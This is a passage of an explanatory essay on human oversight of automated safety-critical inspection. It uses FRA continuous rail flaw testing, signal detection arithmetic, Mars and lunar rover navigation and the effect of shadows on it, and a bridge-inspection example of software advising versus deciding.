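# Human oversight of autonomous systems in safety-critical inspection, and the limits of full automation

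## What happens in an inspection, and where can a person take part?

A safety-critical inspection is an examination of something whose failure could injure or kill people, such as a rail, an aircraft wing, a bridge or a reactor vessel, to decide whether it may stay in use. Inspectors once did all of this with their eyes and hand tools. Machines now do much of the looking and measuring, and some also sort what they find.

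Human oversight is the work that people keep, or take on, when this happens. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system. On their account, people monitor what the system does and intervene when something calls for action. They wrote about AI, but the definition fits an ultrasonic rail tester just as well.

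It does not specify where in the inspection the person takes part. An inspection consists of several jobs done one after another, as the inspection of a single weld in a railway track shows.

### One weld, five steps

Repeated loading slowly fatigues a rail's steel, and cracks can grow inside it, including at welds. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety in the United States, allows track owners to search for these cracks with a test car that runs without stopping. FRA's *Rail Integrity and Track Safety Standards* (2020) describes the procedure.

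The first step is collecting data. As the car passes over the weld, its transducers send ultrasonic waves into the rail at several angles, and any discontinuity in the steel reflects part of the sound. Cracks reflect it, but so do bolt holes, rail ends and the finish of a good weld, while a damaged or greasy rail surface can hide a real crack. An operator on board makes sure that the equipment works and that the search is valid. FRA had proposed that this operator also be qualified to interpret the signals, but dropped the idea after the testing company Herzog Services pointed out that interpretation was no longer part of the operator's job.

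Analysts in an office look for possible defects by studying the echoes and comparing them with those from earlier runs over the same spot. If the echo from the weld looks wrong, an analyst lists the weld as a "suspect location".

The next step is measurement, which happens twice in this case. The analyst first estimates the type and size of the flaw from the echo, and this estimate determines how soon a qualified person must test the spot by hand. If the suspected flaw affects 60 percent or more of the rail head at the weld, the railroad has 36 hours after the car passes to send someone. For most smaller flaws, it has 84 hours. The hand test establishes whether there is a defect and, if so, how serious it is.

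The fourth step is the safety judgement, which decides whether the inspected item may stay in use, must be restricted or must be repaired. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defective rails* (2014), a person whom the track owner has designated as qualified determines whether the track may continue in use. This can take more than comparing a measurement with a limit. *Track and Structures Technical Bulletin T-26-01* (Zhang, 2026) informed inspectors that FRA had repealed its "runoff" limit, one of its limits on the track surface. In the text of the repeal, FRA said it expects railroad inspectors to take protective action on a flaw in the track's geometry before it reaches a limit if they are concerned that the track may get worse before the next inspection. A sensor can supply the measurement, but the forecast depends on things like traffic, weather and the history of that stretch of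 track.

The last step is to act on the finding. Even if the designated person lets the track stay in use, no train may run over the defective rail until the owner has repaired or replaced it, or has started the remedial action that the code prescribes for that defect.

### Types and levels of automation

The non-stop car greatly changed the first of these steps but barely affected the last two. Under the older "stop-and-verify" method, the crew stops to check suspect spots as it finds them, which limits testing to about 20 miles of track a day. The continuous method typically covers 80 to 160 miles a day, according to Railway Age's *FRA Green-Lights Continuous Ultrasonic Track Inspection*. But all four methods of rail flaw detection that FRA listed as in use in 2020 still needed a person to interpret the data.

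Calling an inspection "automated" or "manual" is therefore not very informative. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a better description, which distinguishes four types of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each type to a different level. For the weld, collecting data is acquisition, detecting and measuring are analysis, and the safety judgement is decision selection. Continuous rail testing then has a high level of automation in acquisition, a moderate level in analysis and a low level in the other two types.

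They use a ten-point scale for the levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help and the person does everything. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The boundary between advising an inspector and deciding in the inspector's place lies around levels 5 and 6. The computer makes the same suggestion at both levels, but if the person is busy or asleep, nothing happens at level 5, while at level 6 the computer goes ahead.

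*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) uses a coarser scale for AI agents, from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action. The middle level usefully introduces reversibility. A railroad can lift a needless speed restriction the same afternoon, but it cannot take back a train that has already crossed a broken rail. Two systems at the same level of automation may therefore need very different safeguards.

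The four types and ten levels are a good way to record who does what, but a poor guide to how well people will do it. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation changes human work and does not merely replace it. In continuous testing, for example, one operator used to read the signal and check the rail on the spot, but the work is now split among an operator, an analyst and a field verifier, who may never meet. In a reply to their colleague Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions do not match real-life observations.

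### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's power over the process and is most clearly defined by what the person can stop and when.

A person is *in the loop* when the process cannot continue until that person acts. The field verifier is in the loop because a suspect weld does not legally count as defective until a qualified person has tested it. A person is *on the loop* when the process runs by itself while the person watches and can intervene. The operator aboard the test car is roughly in this position during data collection. People are *out of the loop* when a result takes effect before anyone can stop it. They may still study a month of results and retrain or redesign the system, which may prevent later accidents but comes too late to prevent the current one. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, and distinguish it from real-time oversight,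 which can halt or override a single output before it does harm.

Being on the loop is the easiest position to overrate. A supervisor who needs a minute to understand an alarm cannot control a process that finishes in ten seconds, whatever buttons the console has. Gaube and colleagues therefore require that anyone who is to intervene have enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. Zhu and Cai likewise call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

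The usual definitions do not specify which process the person can hold up. The verifier is in the loop for declaring a defect, but trains may keep running over the suspect weld during the 36 or 84 hours before the hand test.

Two rail unions, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division and the Brotherhood of Railroad Signalmen, objected to this. They wanted railroads to protect every suspected defect before verifying it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, also worried that hazardous defects could go unverified for more than 12 hours. FRA replied that an indication shows only that a defect might exist. It also said that more than ten years of trials supported the longer deadlines, and that stricter conditions would discourage railroads from adopting a method that lets them test more often.

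FRA made two exceptions. If the data indicate a broken rail whose ends have separated, the railroad must protect the track at once, based on what the analyst sees on the screen. If nobody has tested a suspect location by the deadline, the railroad must apply the most restrictive remedial action for the suspected type and size of defect.

Under the second exception, trains can keep running if a verifier fails to turn up, but the railroad must restrict them once the deadline passes. This safeguard only works if someone notices the missed deadline and imposes the restriction. FRA also exempts extra tests that a railroad runs beyond the required minimum from the deadlines.

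### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory provides the standard terms for describing how well a person or machine can tell a cracked weld from a sound one, which is a separate question from who may stop what. A weld is either cracked or sound, and an inspector or detector can call it either one, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The weld is cracked | The weld is sound |
|---|---|---|
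| Answer: "defect" | Hit | False alarm |
| Answer: "no defect" | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of cracked welds that get the answer "defect", and the false alarm rate is the share of sound welds that get the same answer. Neither rate means much alone, because an inspector who called every weld defective would have a perfect hit rate without distinguishing cracked welds from sound ones.

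The theory therefore separates two properties. *Sensitivity* is how well the inspector or system tells defective items from sound ones. *Response bias* is the readiness to answer one way or the other when the evidence is unclear. Two analysts may read echoes equally well and still produce very different lists, because one of them reports every oddity and the other waits for a clear signal. The usual measure of sensitivity is

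d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 percent gives a z of 0, and a rate of 84 percent gives about 1. d' measures the distance between the average evidence from cracked welds and the average evidence from sound welds, in units of their spread. If the two rates are equal, d' is zero and the answers carry no information about the weld. A detector with a 95 percent hit rate and a 2 percent false alarm rate has a d' of 1.64 + 2.05, or about 3.7, which is very good. The formula assumes that both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of equal width, which may not hold for real echoes.

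### When cracks are rare

Suppose a railroad runs this very good detector over 10,000 welds, of which 10 are cracked. The detector flags 95 percent of the cracked welds, or 9.5 on average. It also flags 2 percent of the 9,990 sound welds, or about 200 false alerts. The person who reviews the output receives about 209 alerts, of which about 1 in 22 is real.

The chance that an alert is correct differs from the 95 percent hit rate because it also depends on the false alarm rate and on prevalence, the share of inspected items that have a defect. With prevalence p, hit rate H and false alarm rate F, the share of alerts that are real is pH / (pH + (1 − p)F). If 1,000 of the 10,000 welds were cracked, the same detector would give 950 true alerts and 180 false ones, so about five alerts in six would be real.

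The railroad could reduce false alerts by raising the detector's alert threshold, but the detector would then miss more cracked welds. The table below holds d' at 3.7 and varies only the threshold, again with 10 cracked welds in 10,000.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Cracked welds flagged | False alerts | Alerts per cracked weld flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 79% | 0.2% | 7.9 | 20 | 3.5 |
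| As in the example | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 200 | 22 |
| Lenient | 99% | 8.5% | 9.9 | 850 | 87 |

The strict setting gives the reviewer much less to check but misses two in ten cracked welds. Only a more sensitive detector or a second source of evidence can reduce both the reviewer's workload and the number of missed cracks.

A reviewer who dismissed all 209 alerts without looking would be correct about 95 percent of the time but would let through every crack the detector had found. Overall accuracy is therefore a nearly worthless measure of a reviewer's performance, even before considering how rare defects affect human attention.

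A reviewer can improve on the detector's alerts by using evidence the detector did not have. Suppose the reviewer tests each flagged weld by hand, with the same 95 and 2 percent rates and with errors unrelated to the detector's. About 9 true alerts and 4 false ones then remain, so roughly two in three are real. The gain shrinks if the same odd weld finish causes errors in both tests. A reviewer who sees only alerts cannot find a crack that the detector missed.

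Real rail testing has similar odds. Analysts commonly sort suspect locations into three priorities: priority one for suspected defects that would need the most urgent remedies, priority two for clear signals of something less severe, and priority three for unfamiliar or questionable echoes. In data from FRA's trials, hand tests confirmed 95 to 99 percent of priority-one suspects, 65 to 70 percent of priority-two suspects, and fewer than 2 percent of priority-three suspects. The last rate is lower than the example's 1 in 22, yet priority-three suspects supplied about 85 percent of all the defects confirmed by hand.

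These figures imply, by rough arithmetic, that for every 100 confirmed defects, verifiers made more than 4,000 visits to priority-three locations and perhaps 20 to all the others. A railroad that skipped the priority-three visits would avoid nearly all of the work but miss most of the defects. The most serious suspected defects are in priority one, so the 85 percent of defects found at priority-three locations may not account for 85 percent of the danger. But FRA holds that any verified defect can lead to sudden failure, and it kept the requirement to check every suspected defect.

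We cannot calculate a hit rate, or therefore d', from these figures, because verifiers go only where an analyst has suspected a defect. A cracked weld that no analyst suspected is not counted. Evidence about misses has to come from other sources, such as rails that later break in service. FRA requires railroads that use continuous testing to report these breaks every year for each segment of track.

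## Why do planetary rovers still need people, and what do shadows do to them?

A planetary rover inspects the ground ahead of it. Before every short drive, a person or a program has to judge whether that ground will support the vehicle. A bad judgement can end a mission, though it injures nobody. Distance makes rovers an unusually clear case, because nobody can supervise a drive on Mars while it is happening. A railroad, by contrast, can choose whether to keep a person aboard its test car.

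### One set of commands a day

A radio signal takes 8 to 42 minutes to travel to Mars and back, according to Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007) in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*. All three worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on Spirit and Opportunity, the twin rovers that landed in January 2004. In their fastest driving mode, these rovers covered 124 metres an hour. At that speed, a rover that photographed a rock would travel another 17 to 87 metres before an order to stop could reach it.

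Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues note in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that time on the Deep Space Network, the antennas through which NASA reaches its spacecraft, is also limited. The team therefore usually sent one set of commands each morning of the Martian day, or sol, and got pictures and data back at the end of it. The Moon is close enough for live control, and Soviet operators steered the Lunokhod rovers this way over more than 40 kilometres in the 1970s.

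People on Earth planned the rover's drives between receiving its data in the evening and sending commands the next morning. Mobility engineers worked out where the rover was and what state it was in, and scientists chose the targets. Rover planners then measured rocks in the pictures, picked waypoints, drew "keep-out zones" around hazards and rehearsed the drive in a simulator. In the first months they needed up to 10 hours to plan a drive of 20 to 40 metres. Later they often planned more than 100 metres in two to four hours.

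People are in the loop once a sol, when they send the commands the rover needs to move, but not during the drive, so software has to supervise it. Eight times a second, the software compares measurements such as the rover's tilt and suspension angles with preset limits, and it halts the drive if one goes over. In a mode called guarded motion, it can also block a command from Earth when the ground ahead looks unsafe. On Spirit's sol 147, this kept the rover from driving into a rock that its planners had not allowed for.

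### From two pictures to a short drive

To look ahead, the rover photographs the ground with two cameras mounted side by side. Software takes a small patch of the left picture and searches for the same patch in the right one. The patch sits a little further to one side in the second picture, and this shift, the disparity, gives the distance:

Z = fB / d

Here Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the separation of the cameras and d the disparity in pixels. The navigation cameras on the 2004 rovers were 20 centimetres apart and had a 45-degree field of view, and the onboard software used images 256 pixels wide. A rock 4 metres away therefore shifts by about 15 pixels between the two images, and a rock 20 metres away by about 3. A one-pixel error misplaces the near rock by about a quarter of a metre and the far one by 5 metres or more.

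Matching depends on the patch looking different from its neighbours. Opportunity landed in a small crater full of very fine soil, and its first stereo pictures yielded hardly any three-dimensional data. This was partly because the images were heavily compressed, and pictures with less compression worked. But the wide-angle cameras near the ground, which JPL had used in almost all its tests of autonomous driving, could not resolve the soil at the size the software used, so the team had to switch Opportunity's hazard detection to the cameras on its mast.

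The matched points formed a three-dimensional cloud, which a program called GESTALT (Grid-based Estimation of Surface Traversability Applied to Local Terrain) turned into a map of squares 20 centimetres across. For each square, GESTALT fitted a flat disc 2.6 metres wide, representing the rover, to the surrounding points. It checked how steeply the disc tilted (the limit was typically 20 degrees), how rough the ground under it was (7 centimetres), and whether that ground included a step too high to climb (20 centimetres). The worst of these results became the square's "goodness".

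Next the software laid dozens of candidate paths, mostly arcs and turns on the spot, over the map and added up the goodness of the squares each one touched. It favoured paths that led towards the goal and needed little change of steering. If the best path scored too low, the rover took pictures in the opposite direction and tried again. If that failed too, the drive ended. When the rover found a good enough path, it followed it, typically for about half a metre, then repeated the procedure.

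The first version of GESTALT used on Mars treated small mounds, about the size of a baseball pitcher's mound, as impassable. After an update the rover could cross them, but JPL's planners still found that they could very often drive safely through areas that the program classified as unsafe. In signal detection terms, its response bias favoured "hazard", which led to false alarms. NASA Tech Briefs reported in 2007 that the rover could also get stuck when a large obstacle lay between it and its goal, because the scores for avoiding hazards and the scores for heading to the goal cancelled each other out. JPL addressed this with a route planner called Field D*, which estimates how hard it would be to reach the goal from the end of each arc.

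Perseverance, which landed in 2021, uses GESTALT's successor, Enhanced Navigation (ENav). NASA calls the whole self-driving system AutoNav, both on this rover and on earlier ones. Spee (2025), in *Deep Learning Obstacle Detection on a Planetary Rover*, compares GESTALT and ENav. GESTALT ran on processors too slow to merge the height maps from successive pictures, so it kept only the safety scores and lost the shape of the ground. ENav calculates where each wheel would rest and how much clearance the rover's belly would have, so Perseverance can straddle a rock that GESTALT would have steered around. The rover also has a separate computer for images, which lets it plan its next move while driving.

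Both programs assess ground by its shape. A sand slope and a rock slope at the same angle look alike on a height map, but only the sand can trap a rover. People can usually tell sand from rock in a photograph, so on all these missions they have decided which areas to avoid because of their material.

### Measuring motion from pictures

A map of hazards is only useful if the rover's position on it is right. Estimating that position by counting wheel turns works well on firm, level ground but badly where wheels slip. Over four sols, Opportunity drove 19 metres on the slope of a crater, and the position calculated from its wheels and motion sensors was nearly 5 metres from the corrected one.

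The correction came from visual odometry, which estimates motion by comparing pictures from before and after a short move. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, describe the procedure. The software first picks out points that are easy to recognise, such as the corners of rocks, and finds their positions by stereo matching. The rover drives up to 75 centimetres and takes a second pair of pictures, in which the software looks for the same points. It then searches for the rotation R and the shift T that best satisfy

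P(after) = R · P(before) + T

for all the points P at once. Since the ground has stayed put, any apparent movement of the points must come from the rover.

There are always some wrong matches, which the software removes. It calculates a motion from a few randomly chosen points, often six, and counts how many other points agree with it to within about half a pixel. After many rounds, it keeps the motion that the most points agree with and discards the points that disagree. It then does a final calculation that gives more weight to the points whose positions are more certain.

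By March 2005 the procedure had produced a solution in 590 of 609 attempts on Spirit (97 percent) and 828 of 875 on Opportunity (95 percent). These rates count any solution as a success, even a wrong one. Accuracy is harder to establish because nobody can measure the rover's position on Mars directly. The best evidence comes from eight sols when Opportunity was stuck in sand. Comparison with sharper pictures put the average error below 2 millimetres per step, but the rover was moving no more than 7 centimetres a day, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in normal driving.

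### What shadows do

Darkness can remove the texture that stereo matching needs. Spee lists poor light among the conditions in which stereo vision produces height maps with gaps or wrong heights. Sand causes the same problem in full daylight, and the texture problems that the 2004 rover teams describe come mostly from sand. *M3Depth* (2025) reports that stereo methods based on machine learning also struggle on Mars because the ground has so few distinct features. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes how operators have dealt with this by manually pointing the camera mast at whatever textured ground they can find.

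The edge of a shadow, by contrast, gives the software a sharp line to match. This should do little harm to stereo, because the shadow lies on the ground and both cameras see it at the same moment, so the calculated distance is the distance to the ground. A program that recognises obstacles by their appearance might still classify the dark shape as a rock or a hole. *MARE* (Castilla-Arquillo and Olivares-Mendez, 2026), a paper on simulating lunar rovers, lists this as an expected difficulty but gives no example from a mission. Shadows could also cause errors in visual odometry, because a rock's shadow moves as the Sun does, though slowly on Mars. In the three minutes that one step took on the 2004 rovers, the tip of a shadow half a metre long would shift by about half a centimetre.

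The rover's own shadow is a much bigger problem because it travels with the rover. On Opportunity's sol 235, the cameras pointed at a patch of ground with two small rocks, far apart. The software found some points on the rocks but more on the rover's shadow, which was the largest shape in the picture. Because the shadow moved with the cameras, it stayed in roughly the same place in the picture, as the ground would if the rover were standing still. The rover was moving forward, but the points on the shadow were more numerous and more consistent, so the software relied on them and calculated a wrong position.

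The 2019 paper on mast planning attributes this failure to a lack of useful features. That is correct but incomplete. More texture on the ground would have outweighed the shadow, but the software still reached a wrong answer and used it, while the paper's explanation makes it sound as if the software found no answer.

Whether visual odometry gives no solution or a wrong one matters more than what caused the error. When it tracks too few points or cannot converge on a solution, the rover keeps the position estimate from its wheels and records the failure, so planners can write commands that stop the drive after a set number of failures. A wrong solution is not flagged as a failure. If the software calculates too little motion, a check for spinning wheels may halt a healthy rover, losing a day. Near a keep-out zone, the same error could be dangerous because the rover may be closer to the obstacle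 than its software calculates.

Wrong solutions were rare. Besides sol 235, Maimone and colleagues report them only on sols 137 and 141, when a bad setting had let the tracked points bunch up in one small area. But the team had never seen a wrong solution during testing on Earth. Testing also hadn't shown them that the wide-angle cameras would be useless for visual odometry on Mars, because those cameras did well in JPL's indoor test area, largely because the software was tracking features on the walls.

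The team responded to the wrong solutions by changing both the software and how people planned drives. From February 2005, planners could limit how far an update might move or turn the rover, based on what they expected of the terrain. The software treated anything beyond those limits as a failed update, so some wrong readings became missing ones. After sol 235, drivers also had to account for the shadow whenever they planned a drive with visual odometry.

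### Long shadows at the lunar poles

Near the Moon's poles, the Sun stays within a few degrees of the horizon, so shadows are long. They are also almost completely dark because there is no atmosphere to scatter light into them. The rover's own shadow can fill a large part of its camera images.

Castilla-Arquillo and Olivares-Mendez measured how shadows affect stereo vision in their simulator, where the true distance to every point is known. A simulated rover drove the same 5 metres with the Sun at six different heights. For sunlit and shadowed ground separately, they recorded how much of the ground stereo vision could estimate a distance for, and how many of those estimates were wrong by more than 10 percent. Results for five of the six heights are shown here.

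| Height of the Sun | Ground in shadow | Distance found, sunlit | Distance found, shadowed | Wrong by over 10%, sunlit | Wrong by over 10%, shadowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 86.7% | 93.4% | 84.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 10° | 65.7% | 91.2% | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 20° | 31.0% | 90.1% | 79.5% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 30° | 9.9% | 86.1% | 57.4% | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| 45° | 0.3% | 74.2% | 46.8% | 4.6% | 21.1% |

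They conclude that shadows mainly cause missing distances, not wrong ones. Their numbers support this for a low Sun, which a polar rover would face. The shadowed ground has more gaps, but the distances the software finds there are no worse than in sunlight. The conclusion fails for a high Sun. At 45 degrees, about a fifth of the distances in shadow are badly wrong. Very little ground is in shadow at that angle, but what remains lies in small patches behind rocks and crater rims, where distance changes abruptly and a rover most needs accurate distances.

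These results all come from a computer-generated Moon, and real cameras in real darkness may do worse. The simulated results are more encouraging for the rover's own shadow. A neural network trained on simulated images marked that shadow almost perfectly on simulated terrain it had not seen before, and software could then ignore the marked area. In 84 real pictures from an indoor replica of the lunar surface, one network still identified the rover's shadow accurately, but another marked rover shadow where there was none.

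To cope with shadows, NASA fitted its polar rover, VIPER, with headlights and kept human drivers. VIPER is meant to look for ice near the Moon's south pole, where the signal delay is short enough for people on Earth to check each short stretch before the rover drives it. The headlights reveal some texture in the dark, but they also make rocks cast new shadows, which shift whenever the rover moves. This approach has not yet been tested on the Moon. NASA cancelled the mission in July 2024 because of its cost and delays, but in September 2025 it gave Blue Origin a contract with an option to deliver the finished rover in late 2027.

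### How the 2004 teams chose

On Mars, the drivers of Spirit and Opportunity had to decide every day how much to let the rovers drive themselves. In a directed drive, the rover followed a path people had specified, without checking the ground ahead. At the other extreme, it could check the ground, choose its own path and measure its motion from pictures. Each of these tasks took minutes on a 20-megahertz processor. The table combines top speeds from Biesiadecki and colleagues with distances that Maimone and colleagues recorded up to August 2005.

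| Driving mode | Looks ahead for hazards? | Top speed (metres per hour) | Share of Spirit's distance | Share of Opportunity's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | No | 124 | 9% | 33% |
| Steering itself to a waypoint, without hazard checks | No | 96 | 46% | 32% |
| With visual odometry | No | 10 | 16% | 11% |
| AutoNav, including guarded motion | Yes | 10 to 36 | 28% | 23% |
| AutoNav with visual odometry | Yes | 6 | 3 metres in all | None |

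The most capable driving mode was about 20 times slower than the simplest, and the rovers could usually drive for only one and a half to two hours a sol. So on flat ground the planners had the rover drive "blind" for as far as they could see that the way was safe, up to 70 metres on Spirit's plain and at first over 100 on Opportunity's. AutoNav then took over. A rover might cover 50 metres blind in 25 minutes and another 20 with AutoNav in the next hour. With AutoNav alone, the same 70 metres could take two to seven hours.

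The rovers needed visual odometry on slopes because they always slipped there. Running AutoNav as well took roughly twice as long, so the teams almost never did it. Instead, people had to find the obstacles in advance and draw keep-out zones, and the software only tracked how close the rover was to the zones.

On sol 109, Spirit had better information than the people on Earth did. It was to drive over a rise 50 metres away and down ground that no one had yet seen from the surface. It could continue only by using AutoNav, and later pictures showed that AutoNav had correctly steered around large rocks.

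Speed and energy therefore explain a good part of the human role on these rovers. A slow processor accounted for much of the low share of autonomous driving in 2005, so that share is a poor measure of how well machines judge terrain.

### Ground that people misjudged

The planners' great advantage was that they could recognise sand, but this did not always help. On one hillside, Spirit made no progress on a 16-degree slope. A few metres further on, it climbed a 19-degree slope with only 20 percent slip, though the planners could see no difference between the two surfaces.

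On sol 446, Opportunity failed to climb a ripple of sand. It had crossed many others without trouble, and long blind drives over them had become routine. The rover had no instruction to check its progress, so it kept turning its wheels far enough to cover 50 metres on open ground, but its tracks near the ripple were only 2 metres long. The wheels ended up more than half buried. The team named the ripple Purgatory and needed 39 sols to free the rover.

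The escape relied on visual odometry, which used the rover's own tracks as texture. Each command told the rover to drive 2 metres, and on many sols it moved about a millimetre. The planners had decided in advance that if the software could no longer follow the tracks, the rover had probably moved a good distance, and all driving should stop until people had looked. The software lost the tracks on sol 484, and the rover was free.

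Afterwards the team initially limited blind drives over sand to 5 metres. At the end of each stretch, the rover drove another 20 centimetres and used visual odometry to check whether it had moved. These slip checks later stopped several drives before the rover could dig itself in. Spirit's drivers had learned a similar lesson on sol 339, when a buried, potato-sized rock jammed one of the rover's wheels for a week. More than 100 sols later, on similar ground, they set the rover to monitor slip. It stopped after measuring over 90 percent slip, with several rocks about to fall into its wheels.

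Biesiadecki and colleagues count this ability to learn from a single example as a key strength of human planning. People could change their command sequences within days or weeks, while new flight software took months to a year. But in both cases, people adapted only after an accident they had not foreseen.

Even after more than five years of operation on Mars, Spirit broke through a crust in the spring of 2009 into soft sand that neither its drivers nor its software could detect. NASA tried for months to free it, then gave up on moving it again in January 2010.

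### Perseverance and the shrinking human share

Rovers now assess more of their own route because the processor limits them less. Vandi Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations on Perseverance, and her colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2023 that AutoNav evaluated the ground for 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year. The comparable figures for Spirit and Opportunity in 2005 were 28 and 23 percent.

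Perseverance has driven as far as 347.7 metres in a single day and 699.9 metres without human review, according to *Autonomous systems help NASA's Perseverance do more science on Mars* (NASA, 2023). The second distance is about twice the single-day record, so that drive must have taken more than one sol, without people reviewing it even once a day. Both records were set on the fairly flat floor of Jezero Crater, and rovers may have beaten them since.

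Perseverance faced a harder test in the summer of 2023, when it crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. The straight-line distance was 520 metres, but the rover drove 759. Much of the difference came from AutoNav steering around rocks too small to appear in the orbital images people had used to plan the route. The crossing took six sols of autonomous driving. Tyler Del Sesto, a planner for the rover who also worked on the software, thought the older Curiosity rover would probably have needed 12 more sols.

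People still plan the general route and decide which ground to avoid because it might be soft. Research on automating that judgement is still incomplete. Spee built a neural network that finds rocks by their appearance, and on a test rover in the European Space Agency's artificial Mars landscape it detected 94 percent of large rocks at close range. From her results she derives a theoretical collision chance of 7.8 in 10 million for each rock. That equals the chance of missing a rock five times in a row, if the network misses it 6 percent of the time and the misses are unrelated. They may well be related, since a shadow that hides a rock in one picture is likely to hide it in the next. The network also detects only rocks, which height maps already show fairly well, so it would not have detected the sand that trapped Spirit.

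In December 2025, JPL had a generative AI model choose the waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives, a job that human rover planners had always done. Engineers checked the plan and ran the commands through a simulation of the rover before sending them to Mars.

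## How does advising an inspector differ from deciding in the inspector's place?

The AI model that produced waypoints for Perseverance was an adviser, because the rover would have stayed where it was if the engineers checking the waypoints had done nothing. The distinction is harder to draw in inspections, because a bridge or a railway line usually stays in use while people decide what to do about it.

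Suppose a drone takes 10,000 photographs of the underside of a steel road bridge, and one shows a dark line beside a weld. The line may be a fatigue crack or a scratch in the paint. The bridge's owner has image-recognition software and a qualified inspector, and can divide the work between them in at least four ways.

### One dark line, four arrangements

In the most familiar arrangement, the software marks a line in an image that may be a crack, and the inspector decides whether it is one. If the inspector never opens the image, the mark stays on a list and nobody records a crack. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical equivalent called DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments that suggests diagnoses and investigations but leaves the final judgement to the clinician.

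The inspector can also examine all the pictures first, without seeing the software's answers, and the software then points out where it disagrees. If she ignores its comments, her own judgement stands. She still has to look at 10,000 pictures, which saves no labour, so an owner would choose this arrangement to catch errors rather than cut costs.

Most of the savings come from letting the software clear the pictures it rates as sound and send the rest to an inspector. The detector from the rail example, with its 95 percent hit rate, would clear about 9,790 of the 10,000 pictures. If 10 pictures in each survey showed real cracks, the detector would clear one of them every two surveys on average, and no one would look at that picture again.

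Finally, the software could judge the line and act on the result before the inspector hears about it, for example by turning the traffic lights at both ends of the bridge red.

| Arrangement | If the inspector does nothing | Who decides about the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks, inspector judges | The mark waits on a list and traffic continues | The inspector, if she looks at unmarked pictures too |
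| Inspector judges first, software comments | There is no judgement to comment on. Once she has judged, her answer stands | The inspector |
| Software clears sound items and passes on the rest | A cleared picture stays cleared, while the others wait | The software for cleared pictures, the inspector for the others |
| Software judges and acts | The lights turn red, or stay green | The software |

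The middle column uses the boundary between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-point scale as a practical test of who decides. A system is advising if its result takes effect only when the inspector approves it. Otherwise it is deciding, whatever the contract or sales brochure calls it.

An owner has to apply the test to each possible result separately. An inspector who receives 200 marked pictures may be busy all day and feel fully in charge, and she does decide about those pictures. But if she opens only the marked ones, the software has decided about all the others, and the first arrangement has turned into the third. This happens as soon as the inspector runs short of time, even if nobody chose it.

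A second difficulty is that when an item is in use, delaying a decision has the same immediate effect as approving it. Lorries keep crossing the bridge until someone looks at the marked picture. The owner should therefore choose what happens if the review is late. FRA did this for suspect rails that nobody tests by the deadline. Farrell and colleagues describe the same idea in a drone that inspects underground mines. Its engineers wanted it to retrace its path and land safely if it lost its signal, because nobody could then steer it. For the bridge, a weight limit could take effect after 48 hours unless an inspector has examined the line.

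### What a safety judgement weighs

If the dark line turns out to be a crack 5 millimetres deep, detection is finished, but nobody yet knows whether lorries may keep using the bridge.

That depends first on how fast the crack will grow. Engineers commonly estimate this with a relation that Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan published in 1963. In a simplified form that leaves out the shape of the part, it is

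da/dN = C (Δσ √(πa))^m

Here a is the depth of the crack, N the number of times the load comes and goes, and Δσ the change in stress each time. C and m are constants for the material. For structural steel, m is about 3 and a typical C is 6.9 × 10⁻¹², with depth in metres and stress in megapascals. If each lorry changes the stress by 50 megapascals, the crack will take about 2.9 million crossings to grow from 5 to 20 millimetres, or about four years at 2,000 lorries a day.

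The four-year estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. It falls to two years and four months if the lorries stress the steel 20 percent more than assumed, or if the crack is really 8 millimetres deep. With inspections every two years, as is usual for US road bridges, four years leaves a comfortable margin, but two years and four months leaves very little.

The consequences of a failure depend on the structure. On some bridges, neighbouring girders can carry the load if one breaks, but on others a single fracture can bring down the span. Closing the bridge has consequences too, because it costs money and people can die if ambulances have to take a long detour.

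A crude way to combine all this is to compare expected losses. If closing the bridge costs 2 million euros and a collapse would cost 500 million, closure is cheaper once the chance of a collapse before the next inspection exceeds 2/500, or 0.4 percent. A computer can calculate this threshold, but the 500 million includes a price for the people who would die. Many owners would refuse to weigh deaths against the cost of detours, and would instead set a maximum risk and close the bridge above it. Choosing an approach and its numbers means deciding how much danger one group of people may impose on another.

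### Do written limits make the judgement mechanical?

Inspectors rarely weigh such things from scratch, which is a good reply to the argument, often made for keeping inspectors in charge, that only a person can weigh them. Comparing a measurement with a written limit requires no judgment. The US track code prescribes remedial action by type and size of defect. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggested numerical limits, including a maximum tolerable risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public exposed to an activity.

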